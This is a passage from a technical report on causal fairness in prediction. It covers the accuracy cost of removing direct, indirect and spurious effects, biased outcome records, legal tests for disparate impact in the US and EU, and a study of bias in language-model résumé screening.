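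Scoring the predictors against pay without the direct effect reverses the ranking of the first two. If the ratings are also biased, the unconstrained predictor does no better than predicting 1 for everyone.

But ignoring W causes a large loss in every column. Both kinds of discrimination here shift a whole group by a constant, so they change only the between-group part of the loss and leave the within-group part at 1. For the census salaries, removing the indirect effect caused an estimated loss of at least 0.075, of which at most 0.006 came from the gap between the sexes. Even if the whole indirect effect were discrimination of this constant kind, removing it would still add more than 0.06 to the error measured against fair salaries. Biased outcomes can therefore account for the loss from removing a direct effect much more easily than the loss from ignoring a mediator.

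The comparison also depends on the general level of fair pay. If the discrimination consisted only of overpaying group 1, fair pay would be W + noise, and the predictor W + 0.5 would be too high for everyone. Its excess loss would be 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the unconstrained predictor.

### When the fair predictor is the most accurate one

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor on biased records can also be the most accurate of all predictors in an unbiased population. The link between the attribute and the outcome must come from one of two kinds of selection:

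- selection on the outcome, where the attribute and the outcome both influence who enters the records, provided that the outcome has the same overall distribution in the records as in the population;
- selection on the predictors, where the attribute and the other inputs influence who enters the records.

Suppose that half of the people in each of two equally large groups would repay a loan, but selection on the outcome leaves too many repayers from group 1 and too many defaulters from group 0 in the records. The recorded repayment rates are 60% and 40%, as in the earlier loan example, so with no other inputs, the fair prediction of 50% for everyone again increases the error on the records by 0.01. In the population, the fair prediction matches both groups' repayment rates, and the unconstrained predictor's error is 0.01 higher than the fair predictor's.

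The condition on the overall distribution matters. If the recorded rates were 60% and 20%, the fair predictor would predict 40% for everyone, which is 10 points too low. It would still beat the unconstrained predictor but would no longer be the best available.

The theorem also assumes that the association is "purely spurious", which means that among people with the same attribute value, only the inputs that the attribute does not influence carry information about the outcome. This assumption excludes the usual mediator, so the theorem does not apply to the linear example. The theorem does not cover wrongly recorded outcomes either, and Anthis and Veitch found no simple condition for them.

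They tested all three kinds of bias on the Adult census data, to which they added an invented protected attribute. They treated the resulting data as the unbiased population, then distorted the records.

| Bias added | Biased records: unconstrained | Biased records: fair | Unbiased population: unconstrained | Unbiased population: fair | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly recorded outcomes | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
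| Selection on the outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

When outcomes were wrongly recorded, the fair predictor appeared to lose nearly six points of accuracy, but measured against the correct outcomes it gained almost two. It was still almost five points less accurate than a model trained on correct outcomes, so the constraint recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Selection on the predictors made almost no difference to either model.

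In an earlier paper, *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the most accurate classifier under several forms of bias, including labels that are unfairly negative for a disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity requires the model to detect the same share of truly positive cases in each group. To see why this can work, suppose an employer wrongly records a random third of one group's good workers as bad. Those still recorded as good are a random sample of all the good workers in the group, so a model detects the same share in the records as in reality. More generally, *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) shows that, under its models of bias, a classifier's true positive and true negative rates on the biased data are linear combinations of its rates on the original data. Neither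 paper's constraint distinguishes between causal paths.

### Arrests as a measure of offending

Recidivism records show whether the police arrested someone again, not whether that person committed a crime. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that losses measured on such records are weak evidence about public safety.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first trained models on the COMPAS data under demographic parity. Accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else. The outcome in this test was the COMPAS score itself, with 6 to 10 counting as high risk, so these figures measure how well a model reproduces scores that the researchers consider biased. The researchers then used two years of follow-up records as the outcome. The constrained model missed 3 people who reoffended, compared with 90 for the unconstrained model,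 but it wrongly classified 421 people as high risk instead of 231, so total errors rose by about a third. They argue that these records still reflect who gets arrested.

Their evidence that arrests are biased is strongest for drugs. Black people make up 29% of drug arrests in the United States but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Black and white people are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but the police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. A meta-analysis they cite also finds that officers are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones.

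Biased arrests can also affect predictions within a group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, who compare two people with the same arrest record, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood and one from a lightly policed one. The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again, but is probably less likely to commit a crime, because the same number of arrests under heavier policing suggests less offending. Using the neighbourhood therefore improves the prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of crime. Removing it produces a positive measured loss, but no real loss of accuracy in predicting crime.

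Mortgage lending is a clearer case of an unsuitable outcome. In an earlier study that the article summarises, Khern-am-nuai and a co-author reduced the difference in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points for Black applicants and almost 2 points for others. But the recorded outcome was whether a lender had approved the application, so the drop in accuracy measures disagreement with lenders' past decisions and does not show how many more borrowers would default.

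Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and claim that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased against the true target should expect a fairness constraint not to reduce accuracy for that target. This does not follow, because a constraint can remove more than the bias. Suppose recorded reoffending is 13 percentage points higher in one of two equally large groups, and the overall recorded rate is correct. If policing accounts for 4 of these points, the true gap is 9. An unconstrained predictor is then off by 4 points, while demographic parity, which predicts no gap, is off by 9. Their excess losses are 0.0004 and 0.0020. If policing accounts for 10 points, the true gap is 3, and the excess losses are 0.0025 without the constraint and 0.0002 with it. When bias shifts each group's rate by a constant, closing the gap improves accuracy only if bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap.

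So the argument needs an estimate of the average bias in arrests, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge is difficult to calculate. They estimate that Black defendants receive risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and note that another study found a gap of about 11% in pretrial detention. They regard the similarity as a strong indication that biased arrests cause the gap in scores. But it is weak evidence of how large that bias is, because neither figure compares arrests with offences. The drug figures do compare them, but the bias may be quite different for violent crime, which matters most to the courts.

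### A hidden cause of the mediator and the outcome

Even with a correct outcome, an unmeasured factor can distort the causal estimates. Suppose ambition, H, raises both experience and pay:

W = X + H

Y = 1.5X + 0.5W + 0.5H + noise

Since H = W − X, pay also equals X + W + noise. If H has the same distribution as the noise it replaces, the records have the same distribution as in the original linear example. An analyst who cannot observe ambition will conclude that the direct effect and the path through experience each contribute 1 to the gap, when they actually contribute 1.5 and 0.5. Among people with equal experience, members of group 1 are less ambitious on average, because being in group 1 accounts for part of their experience. Comparing them with equally experienced members of group 0 therefore understates the direct effect.

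The predictions use only X and W, so the analyst can still check whether a prediction has a direct or an indirect effect. The error lies in the target for the permitted effect, which Plečko and Bareinboim's definition holds at its size in the true outcome. With normal noise and effects constrained only on average, the losses are:

| | Ambition overlooked | Ambition taken into account |
|---|---|---|
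| Removing the direct effect alone | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Removing the indirect effect alone | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Removing both | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Average share of the direct effect | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Average share of the indirect effect | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Overlooking ambition doesn't change the total loss, but it nearly swaps the two paths' shares of that loss. If the hidden factor instead raised experience but lowered pay, the analyst would overstate the direct effect rather than understate it.

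### Variables in the wrong group

Labelling a confounder as a mediator raises the excess loss of the counterfactually fair predictor in the linear example from 0.20 to 1. A real variable may be a mixture of the two. Suppose X causes only half of the difference in W between the groups, and the other half comes from the neighbourhoods where people grew up. An analyst who treats W as a pure mediator will use the corrected prediction W − X + 1, which has an excess loss of 1. This predictor is still unfair because it subtracts too much. Switching a person's X from 0 to 1 now raises W by only 0.5, so the prediction falls by 0.5. The best linear predictor that is counterfactually fair has an excess loss of about 0.53, so the analyst also overstates how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

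Experts can disagree about the causal diagram for the same dataset. In the COMPAS decomposition, race influences prior offences, and this path accounts for most of the lost accuracy. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, derived a diagram for COMPAS partly with an algorithm that searches the data for causal structure. Their diagram has no causal path from race to the COMPAS score, either directly or through prior offences, so the whole racial gap in scores is spurious. Under this diagram, removing the indirect effect of race would lose no accuracy because there is no such effect, and any loss from closing the gap would come from removing the spurious effect. The two analyses, both co-written by Bareinboim, have different outcomes (reoffending in the first and the score in the second), but they attribute the loss to different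 effects because their diagrams differ.

### Paths that data cannot separate

Some path-specific effects remain unknown even if the diagram is right and there are no hidden causes. Suppose an employer pays a bonus to full-time workers who complete a training course. Sex influences who works full-time, and full-time work affects the bonus both by making workers eligible and by making the course easier to complete. A designer might object to the path through eligibility but accept the one through course completion.

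Suppose 40% of women and 60% of men work full-time. Whatever their sex, 90% of full-time workers and 10% of part-time workers complete the course. Then 36% of women and 54% of men receive the bonus. To isolate the eligibility path, we need to know how many people would receive the bonus if their eligibility followed the hours they would work as a man, while their training followed the hours they would work as a woman. This depends on how many people would work full-time in both cases, but nobody can observe the same person's hours both as a man and as a woman.

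- If everyone who would work full-time as a woman would also do so as a man, 40% would work full-time in both cases and 20% only as men. The bonus would go to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 38%, so the eligibility path adds 2 points to the women's rate of 36%.
- If nobody would work full-time in both cases, the bonus would go to 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, so the path subtracts 30 points.

Both cases produce the same records. The second is far-fetched, but only an assumption about people can exclude it. Researchers call a variable like full-time work a recanting witness because the calculation requires it to have different values on the two paths. Nabi and Benkeser state the general rule that, under their other assumptions, data can determine a path-specific effect only if there is no recanting witness.

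The loss in accuracy from removing such an effect is just as uncertain, since it depends on the square of the effect, and that square could be anything from 0 to 0.09 here. The designer could instead treat both paths through full-time work as one. Their combined effect is the whole 18-point gap, which the data determine, but removing it also removes the path through training that the designer was willing to accept. The standard fairness model avoids the problem the same way, by putting all mediators in a single group. The problem can return when an analyst divides the loss among individual mediators.

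### How wrong could the figures be?

An analyst who can't measure a hidden cause can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much it would affect the results at a given strength. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this method to predictors that use only individual deviations, such as W − X. They built each predictor as if the deviations in different variables were independent. Then they allowed the deviations to be correlated up to a chosen limit, refitted the causal model and recomputed each person's counterfactual record. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between people's actual and counterfactual predictions.

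In data on US law students, they allowed a hidden factor to link earlier grades and admission test scores. Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed roughly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, then rose again. They suspect that model misspecification caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second. The pattern was similar in data from a 2014 survey of UK health service staff, where they allowed hidden factors to link satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

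In both datasets, the fair predictor was less unfair than an unconstrained predictor and one that left out race, at every correlation tested. The comparison is slightly uneven because, for these other two predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they changed when a person's race changed. They also did not report how hidden factors would alter the loss of accuracy.

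In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) calculate upper and lower bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects when hidden factors may link the protected attribute with the outcome, the mediators or the confounders. A parameter sets the maximum strength of these hidden factors; a value of 1 means there are none, and larger values give wider bounds. They also train a neural network to limit the worst-case effects within these bounds. They do not cover hidden factors that link only the mediator and the outcome, like ambition in the example above.

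Rho and colleagues also calculate ranges, but without choosing a maximum strength. Their method repeatedly samples causal models that fit the data and the diagram, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting effects. For race, the spurious effect on the chance of a high COMPAS score is between 23 and 28 percentage points, close to the observed gap of 25. This range is narrow because the diagram sets the other two effects to zero. It does not do so for age, and the ranges there are much wider. People under 30 receive high scores 20 points more often than people over 30. The direct effect of being under 30 is between 3 and 45 points, and the spurious effect is between −26 and +32.

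Squaring the effects makes the ranges for the accuracy loss even wider. Removing a direct effect increases the loss by at most Δ²/4, which is 0.0003 for an effect of 3 points and 0.05 for one of 45 points, so the data on age are compatible with either a negligible or a substantial loss.

Fawkes and colleagues ran a similar analysis for errors in the outcome and in the selection of records, using measures that compare groups without separating causal paths. Realistic amounts of bias often made the bounds too wide to be informative. Demographic parity was the most robust of these measures, presumably because it doesn't use the recorded outcome, which an accuracy loss always does.

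### Matching claims to the evidence

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Humility* that the authority of a fairness claim should be proportionate to the causal evidence for it. They ran three algorithms for finding causal structure on the Adult data. One found a direct path from sex to income and several indirect ones. Another found the direct path from sex but no path from race. The third could not determine the direction of enough links to establish a path from either sex or race. An auditor who ran only the second algorithm might report that race does not influence income, when the result shows only that one algorithm found no path among the recorded variables.

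Zanna and colleagues propose that each causal fairness claim come with a "Causal Card", which lists its assumptions, known omissions and plausible alternative models. The card classifies the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and records what the institution decided to do about it. Even when a claim is unresolved, a risk of serious discrimination may justify precautions.

The same labels could apply to an accuracy loss. In the example with ambition, the total loss of 1.29 would be labeled stable, and its division between the two paths would be labeled assumption-sensitive. An employer who defended the use of experience by citing only the indirect path's estimated share, 0.79, would be relying on the less certain figure.

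Much depends on which alternative models an auditor has to consider, and Zanna and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing them. An organisation could make a figure it likes look stable by comparing only similar diagrams, or make a figure it dislikes look unresolved by adding far-fetched diagrams. Zanna and colleagues also have not yet tested whether auditors would use or understand the cards.

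## Which mediators count as legitimate

A mediator can predict an outcome well because it reflects past discrimination. Fresno County in California used to set the starting pay of some school staff by adding 5% to their previous salary. Under this rule, previous salary is an excellent predictor of current pay, and leaving it out would greatly increase the prediction error. But if earlier employers underpaid women, the rule passes that underpayment on. In 2020 a US appeals court held, in *Rizo v. Yovino*, that the county could not use previous salary to justify paying a woman less than men for the same work.

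*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a similar problem in health care. A risk tool applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the US used predicted costs to judge how sick patients were. Black patients face more barriers to care and so tend to spend less, which made them look healthier. They made up 17.7% of the patients selected for extra care, and correcting the bias would have raised this to 46.5%.

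A variable can improve predictions without influencing the outcome. Suppose we add a variable V = X + noise to the linear example, where the noise has variance 1 and V does not affect pay. If the model may not use X, adding V as an input alongside W lowers the excess loss from 0.20 to 0.17, because V helps predict a person's group. It also widens the gap from 1.2 to 1.33. V does not improve predictions once X is an input. Refitting with X as an input therefore helps detect pure proxies, but it would not expose previous salary, which also predicts pay among people of the same sex.

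### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and five co-authors ask the analyst to label the variables in a causal diagram. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as department choice in their Berkeley admissions example. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy is a variable, such as a name, that the attribute influences and that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction.

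The resolving and proxy labels come with opposite defaults. The skeptic viewpoint, as the paper calls it, forbids a path unless a resolving variable blocks it, while the benevolent viewpoint allows a path unless it passes through a proxy. If an analyst labels department as resolving and first name as a proxy but leaves hobbies unlabelled, the path through hobbies is forbidden under the skeptic viewpoint and allowed under the benevolent one. With dozens of unlabelled mediators, the choice of default could affect accuracy more than any single label.

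If no variable is resolving, the skeptic rule forbids any causal influence of the attribute. If only the true outcome is resolving, the rule becomes a causal counterpart of equalized odds.

A proxy can influence a model's predictions even when it isn't one of the inputs. Suppose that speaking another language at home lowers applicants' scores on a written test by 5 points. A model that uses the test score but not home language still penalises these applicants. To cancel the penalty, the model can add 5 points to the test score of anyone who speaks another language at home. Changing a person's home language would then not change the prediction, but individual differences in test scores would remain, as would any other influence of ethnicity on the score.

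The 5 points have to be a causal effect. The raw difference between the two language groups would also include ethnicity's other effects on test scores, so subtracting it would correct too much. Removing unresolved discrimination from a feature is also difficult because the predictor generally needs the protected attribute itself, as it does when correcting mediators.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis by Kilbertus, describes the labelling of mediators as a deliberate judgement. The method does not test whether a label is right.

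### Business-necessity sets

Plečko and Bareinboim label whole paths instead of variables. Their fair predictor keeps the effects in the business-necessity set at their real size and removes the others. An auditor can check an existing predictor by estimating each effect on both the outcome and the predictions, then testing whether the effects in the set are the same size in both and the others are absent from the predictions.

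Their example is a hypothetical court in Broward County that permits the spurious effect of race, through age and sex, but not the direct effect or the effect through criminal records. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, and a positive number means a higher rate for non-white defendants. Northpointe is the company that developed COMPAS.

| Effect of race | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictions |
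|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Indirect | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
| Spurious | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |

Northpointe's predictions fail on both the direct and indirect effects. They would fail on the direct effect even if the court had permitted it, because a permitted effect must match the one in the outcome, and the outcome has no direct effect. Similarly, if the court permitted the use of criminal records, the predictions still should not exaggerate their effect. The indirect effect looks larger in the predictions than in actual reoffending, although the 95% ranges overlap slightly.

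Plečko and Bareinboim call the choice of permitted effects in this example arbitrary and expect social consensus and the law to settle it in practice. Once someone has judged which effects are legitimate, their framework turns that judgement into numerical targets.

### The burdens in US employment law

Since 1991, section 703(k) of Title VII has set out how a claim of disparate impact proceeds:

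1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

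Plečko and Bareinboim describe the plaintiff as the one who argues business necessity, but the statute gives that burden to the employer.

For the first step, agencies and courts often start with the four-fifths rule from 1978 federal guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Title VII does not govern student admissions, but applying the rule to the Berkeley figures shows how much the result depends on what counts as the practice. Women's overall admission rate was 68% of men's, which fails the rule. Taken separately, five of the six departments pass. Only department A fails, and there men's admission rate was 76% of women's.

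The worker normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but the statute lets the worker challenge a decision process as a whole if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A learned model with hundreds of interacting inputs might qualify. An employer could reply that a path-by-path decomposition separates the elements, at least into broad groups.

Business necessity is a defence only for practices like these. Under Section 703(k), business necessity does not excuse intentional discrimination, so nothing in this part of the law corresponds to a business-necessity set that includes the direct effect. Title VII has a separate, narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a certain sex, religion or national origin, but it does not cover race.

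A zero direct effect does not rule out everything the law treats as intentional discrimination either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that a worker can also establish an unlawful practice by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors motivated the decision too.

### Excess loss as evidence

Measured losses could matter at the second and third steps. Take an employer in the linear example who leaves X out and predicts from experience alone. The most accurate predictor gives experience a weight of 1.2. Lower weights, with the intercept adjusted, narrow the gap at a growing cost:

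| Weight of experience | Group gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

At the second step, the employer could point to the last row, since ignoring experience makes the error two and a half times as large. At the third step, the worker could point to the second row. A weight of 1 closes a sixth of the gap and raises the error by only 4%, and the prediction doesn't require knowing anyone's group. The employer has a strong case for using experience but a weak one for giving it a weight of 1.2, because the extra 0.2 only helps to guess the group.

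A court would still have to decide whether 4% is too much, because the statute gives no figure. A strict reading would require the alternative to work exactly as well, so any measurable loss would rule it out. Almost no alternative would then pass the third step, since a constrained predictor can never outperform the best unconstrained one on the same records.

The outcome also has to measure job performance, because that is what job-relatedness concerns. A loss of accuracy in predicting past hiring decisions or previous pay proves little. To rely on the second or last row, an employer would need records of how well people did the work.

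Some of the corrections that lose the least accuracy may not be legally available as alternatives. Section 703(l) forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. A correction such as W − X would conflict with this rule if W were a test score.

### The European test

European Union law applies a similar test but divides the burden of proof differently. Under the 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, a neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is objectively justified, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once the worker establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

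An excess loss could bear on both requirements. If removing a mediator does not reduce accuracy, using it is hardly an appropriate means of predicting well. If a predictor that relies less on the mediator is almost as accurate, it is hard to call the heavier reliance necessary. In the linear example, a European employer would have to explain why a weight of 1 is not good enough, while under Title VII the worker has to propose that alternative.

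The court may also weigh the harm against the aim. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, citing tampering. The Court of Justice told the national court to consider whether the disadvantages were disproportionate to the company's aims, even if no other measure would work as well. A large loss in accuracy from removing a criterion would therefore not automatically justify keeping it.

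Accuracy may not justify a direct effect at all. A directive on goods and services once let insurers charge men and women different prices if accurate actuarial data supported the difference. The Court of Justice struck down this provision in 2011, in *Test-Achats*, because it conflicted with equal treatment of the sexes. For other cases, Plečko and Bareinboim cite two legal papers for the claim that some European rulings have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a justification.

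### Enforcement since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, including those under Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, which fall under Title VI, a different part of the Civil Rights Act.

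Section 703(k) remains in force because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still bring their own cases, though without the agency's investigators and lawyers.

Some states have gone the other way. California rules in force since October 2025 make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to claims about automated hiring systems. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. The ZIP code ban in effect writes the benevolent viewpoint into law for one variable.

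### Splitting the mediators in AI résumé screening

The standard fairness model puts all mediators in one group, but the law may accept one and reject another. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) divide the mediators on a résumé into job qualifications (education and years of experience) and demographic proxies (name and address).

Yu and colleagues needed résumés in which sex, education and experience are related as they are in real life. Many earlier audits took a fixed résumé and changed the name, which breaks those links. Yu and colleagues instead drew people aged 18 to 44 from a US census survey, estimated their experience from a long-running household panel, and added first names and surnames from official records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into text, producing 60,884 résumés for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

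Language models, some of which could also read images, scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for suitability. The models were small or are now old, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. The 120 cases covered five occupations, three résumé formats and two protected attributes (gender and race), with four models for each combination.

Splitting the indirect effect between qualifications and proxies requires a rule for mediators that may influence each other. Yu and colleagues switch the qualifications to their values for the other group, then do the same for the proxies. They repeat this in the reverse order and average the results. The two parts add up to the whole indirect effect.

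- In 53 of the 120 cases, both the qualifications and the proxies had a statistically significant effect.
- In 6 cases only the qualifications mattered, and in another 6 only the proxies did.
- In 6 cases, significant direct and indirect effects cancelled, so the total effect was close to zero.
- In 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé had no photo, and so did not show gender or race explicitly, there was still a significant direct effect.

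Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

A model that sees only the résumé can respond only to what is on it, so a complete set of mediators would leave no direct effect. The 49 direct effects are therefore puzzling. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer gender or race from names or education and use it, but an effect that operates through a name is a proxy effect, not a direct one.

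The estimation method is the likely explanation. To keep the estimates stable, Yu and colleagues grouped first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and states into four regions, so differences between names within a category can show up as a direct effect. The method also has to estimate how a model would score men with female-typical names, and the data contain few such men.

One set of results for accountants suggests how much this may matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave men 1.1 points more than women in total. The estimated direct effect favoured men by 5.3 points, the proxies favoured women by 6.2, and the qualifications favoured men by 2.0. The direct and proxy effects are large, opposite in sign and come mostly from the same names, so they look like one small effect, favouring women by about one point, that the method could not divide.

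Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias deliberately built into a model. They also say the variables could be sorted in other ways. The addresses they use give only the state, while redlining works by neighbourhood.

The study cannot show that the effects through education and experience are a business necessity. Nobody did the jobs, so there is no outcome to measure a loss of accuracy against. An employer would have to supply that evidence.

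### Which features people think it is fair to use

Another way to choose mediators is to ask people. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača and co-authors (2018) surveyed 576 people about predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They identified eight considerations behind the answers, including whether a feature is relevant, reliable, and chosen by the defendant. They could predict with more than 85% accuracy whether a respondent would consider a feature fair to use from that respondent's ratings on these eight points. Respondents disagreed considerably.

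Only some of the eight points concern discrimination. Someone may object to using the criminal records of a defendant's friends because the defendant did not commit those crimes, even if the records had no connection with race. A causal decomposition by race would not capture this objection.

In a companion paper of the same year, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, the group measured how acting on such judgements affects a model's accuracy and the equality of its outcomes. They scored a model by the share of people who consider all its features fair. Adding a feature can never raise this score, so the most accurate model tends to score badly. The researchers also asked people whether they would accept a feature if it made predictions more accurate, and whether they would accept it if it widened the disparity between groups. On records of reoffending and of police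 stops in New York, choosing features that people accept reduced equality of outcomes only slightly, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

These losses come from dropping features altogether, which reduces accuracy more than any other way of constraining a mediator. Correcting the feature or reducing its weight might lose less accuracy, but the surveys included no question about whether people would accept a corrected version.

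The result of a majority vote on which mediators are legitimate would also depend on who votes. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača et al., 2022) found that people's political views and personal experience of bail decisions affect which features they consider fair in that setting. Surveys can show where people will object to a choice of mediators, but they do not produce a single list of legitimate ones.

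### Is department choice an effect of sex?

All these proposals treat sex and department choice as separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a mistake. Causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a mechanism that one could in principle change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are instead part of what sex is as a social category.

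They compare sex with being Catholic. A researcher might try to measure the direct effect of being Catholic while holding fixed attendance at Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection and the pope's authority. A single Catholic can skip Mass, but if no Catholics had ever held these beliefs or followed these practices, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. The beliefs and practices make up Catholicism, much as hydrogen and oxygen make up water, rather than following from a separate fact of being Catholic.

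In the same way, they argue, part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that more men apply to mathematics departments and that people associate mathematics with men. Setting women's department choices to those of men would change what the category means, so we have no reason to expect the direct effect to stay the same.

On one view, the patterns that a diagram shows as indirect effects are what make the direct effect discriminatory. Its proponents give the example of an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because he dislikes them. They argue that this is irrational and perhaps unkind, but isn't the kind of discrimination that the law singles out, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. The rejection would mean something different if schools also steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers treated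 them in the same way.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already argued against treating race as something a researcher can change while leaving the rest of a person unchanged. *Modeling Discrimination* gives the example of an auditor who wants to hold education fixed while changing gender, and has to decide what to do with a degree from Barnard, a women's college. The degree is a qualification, but it is plausibly also part of the applicant's gender in the social sense. PopResume avoids the problem by using fictional schools, but an audit of real résumés could not.

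Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that tests for discrimination do not need to change anyone's race. For example, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with stereotypically Black or white names and compared callback rates. They changed a signal of race, and the result is informative because the signal normally tracks race.

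Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but someone can tell buyers that an original is a forgery and see how much less they offer. The value of authenticity is socially constructed, yet authenticity itself is distinct from the label. Likewise, race can be socially constructed and still be distinct from the signals people use to detect it.

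He agrees that such tests do not explain what race is or why discrimination is wrong. In some cases a social question also has to be answered before the test can be run. If an employer fires a man for being married to a man, one can compare him with a woman married to a man or with a woman married to a woman, and the two comparisons give different answers. Which comparison to use depends on whether sexual orientation belongs to the protected category of sex.

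This reply seems to work for the direct path, and better for a predictor than for a human employer, because anyone with access to the predictor can change the sex entry in its input and run it again. The reply is weaker for the indirect path, because changing the name on an application does not show which department the applicant would have chosen as a man. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) similarly argues that path-specific methods are an attempt to represent how race shapes people's lives, but do not fully answer the objection.

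If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the decomposition in the linear example, which assigns a loss of 0.5 to the direct effect and 1.5 to the indirect effect, divides something that has no separate parts. The table of weights for experience would remain valid, because each row depends only on the predictions, the recorded outcomes and the group averages. A worker could still propose a weight of 1 instead of 1.2 without claiming that experience is an effect of sex.

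## Choosing a setting from the decomposition

The decomposition gives the group gap and excess loss of each predictor. Comparing these numbers settles part of the choice between predictors, but the rest depends on which effects people are willing to accept and how much accuracy they would give up to remove the others.

### The procedure

The inputs are an outcome to predict, a measure of loss, and a set of records that includes the protected attribute. The output is one predictor, with a stated tolerance for each forbidden effect and a written reason for the choice.

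| Step | Kind of decision | Who should take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the outcome and the measure of loss | Mostly a value judgement | The organisation and the people it makes predictions about |
| 2. Draw the causal diagram | Mostly technical | Subject experts and statisticians |
| 3. Decide which paths to permit | Value judgement, within the law | Affected people, lawyers, the organisation |
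| 4. Train a predictor for each set of removed effects | Technical | Analysts |
| 5. Plot the group gap against the excess loss | Technical | Analysts |
| 6. Discard dominated options | Technical | Analysts |
| 7. Choose an option and a tolerance | Value judgement | Whoever answers for the decision, after hearing affected people |

An option is dominated if another option has neither a larger gap nor a larger loss, and is better on at least one of the two. The options that are not dominated form the Pareto front.

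Steps 2 and 3 should come before anyone sees the losses. A bank that knows closing a path would greatly reduce accuracy has a motive to call that path legitimate. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* that an institution commit to a published diagram, with allowed and forbidden paths marked, before it uses a model. For their credit example, two experts independently proposed the causes of the outcome and labelled each link as admissible or not. Their agreement was 0.81 on which links exist and 0.74 on which are admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

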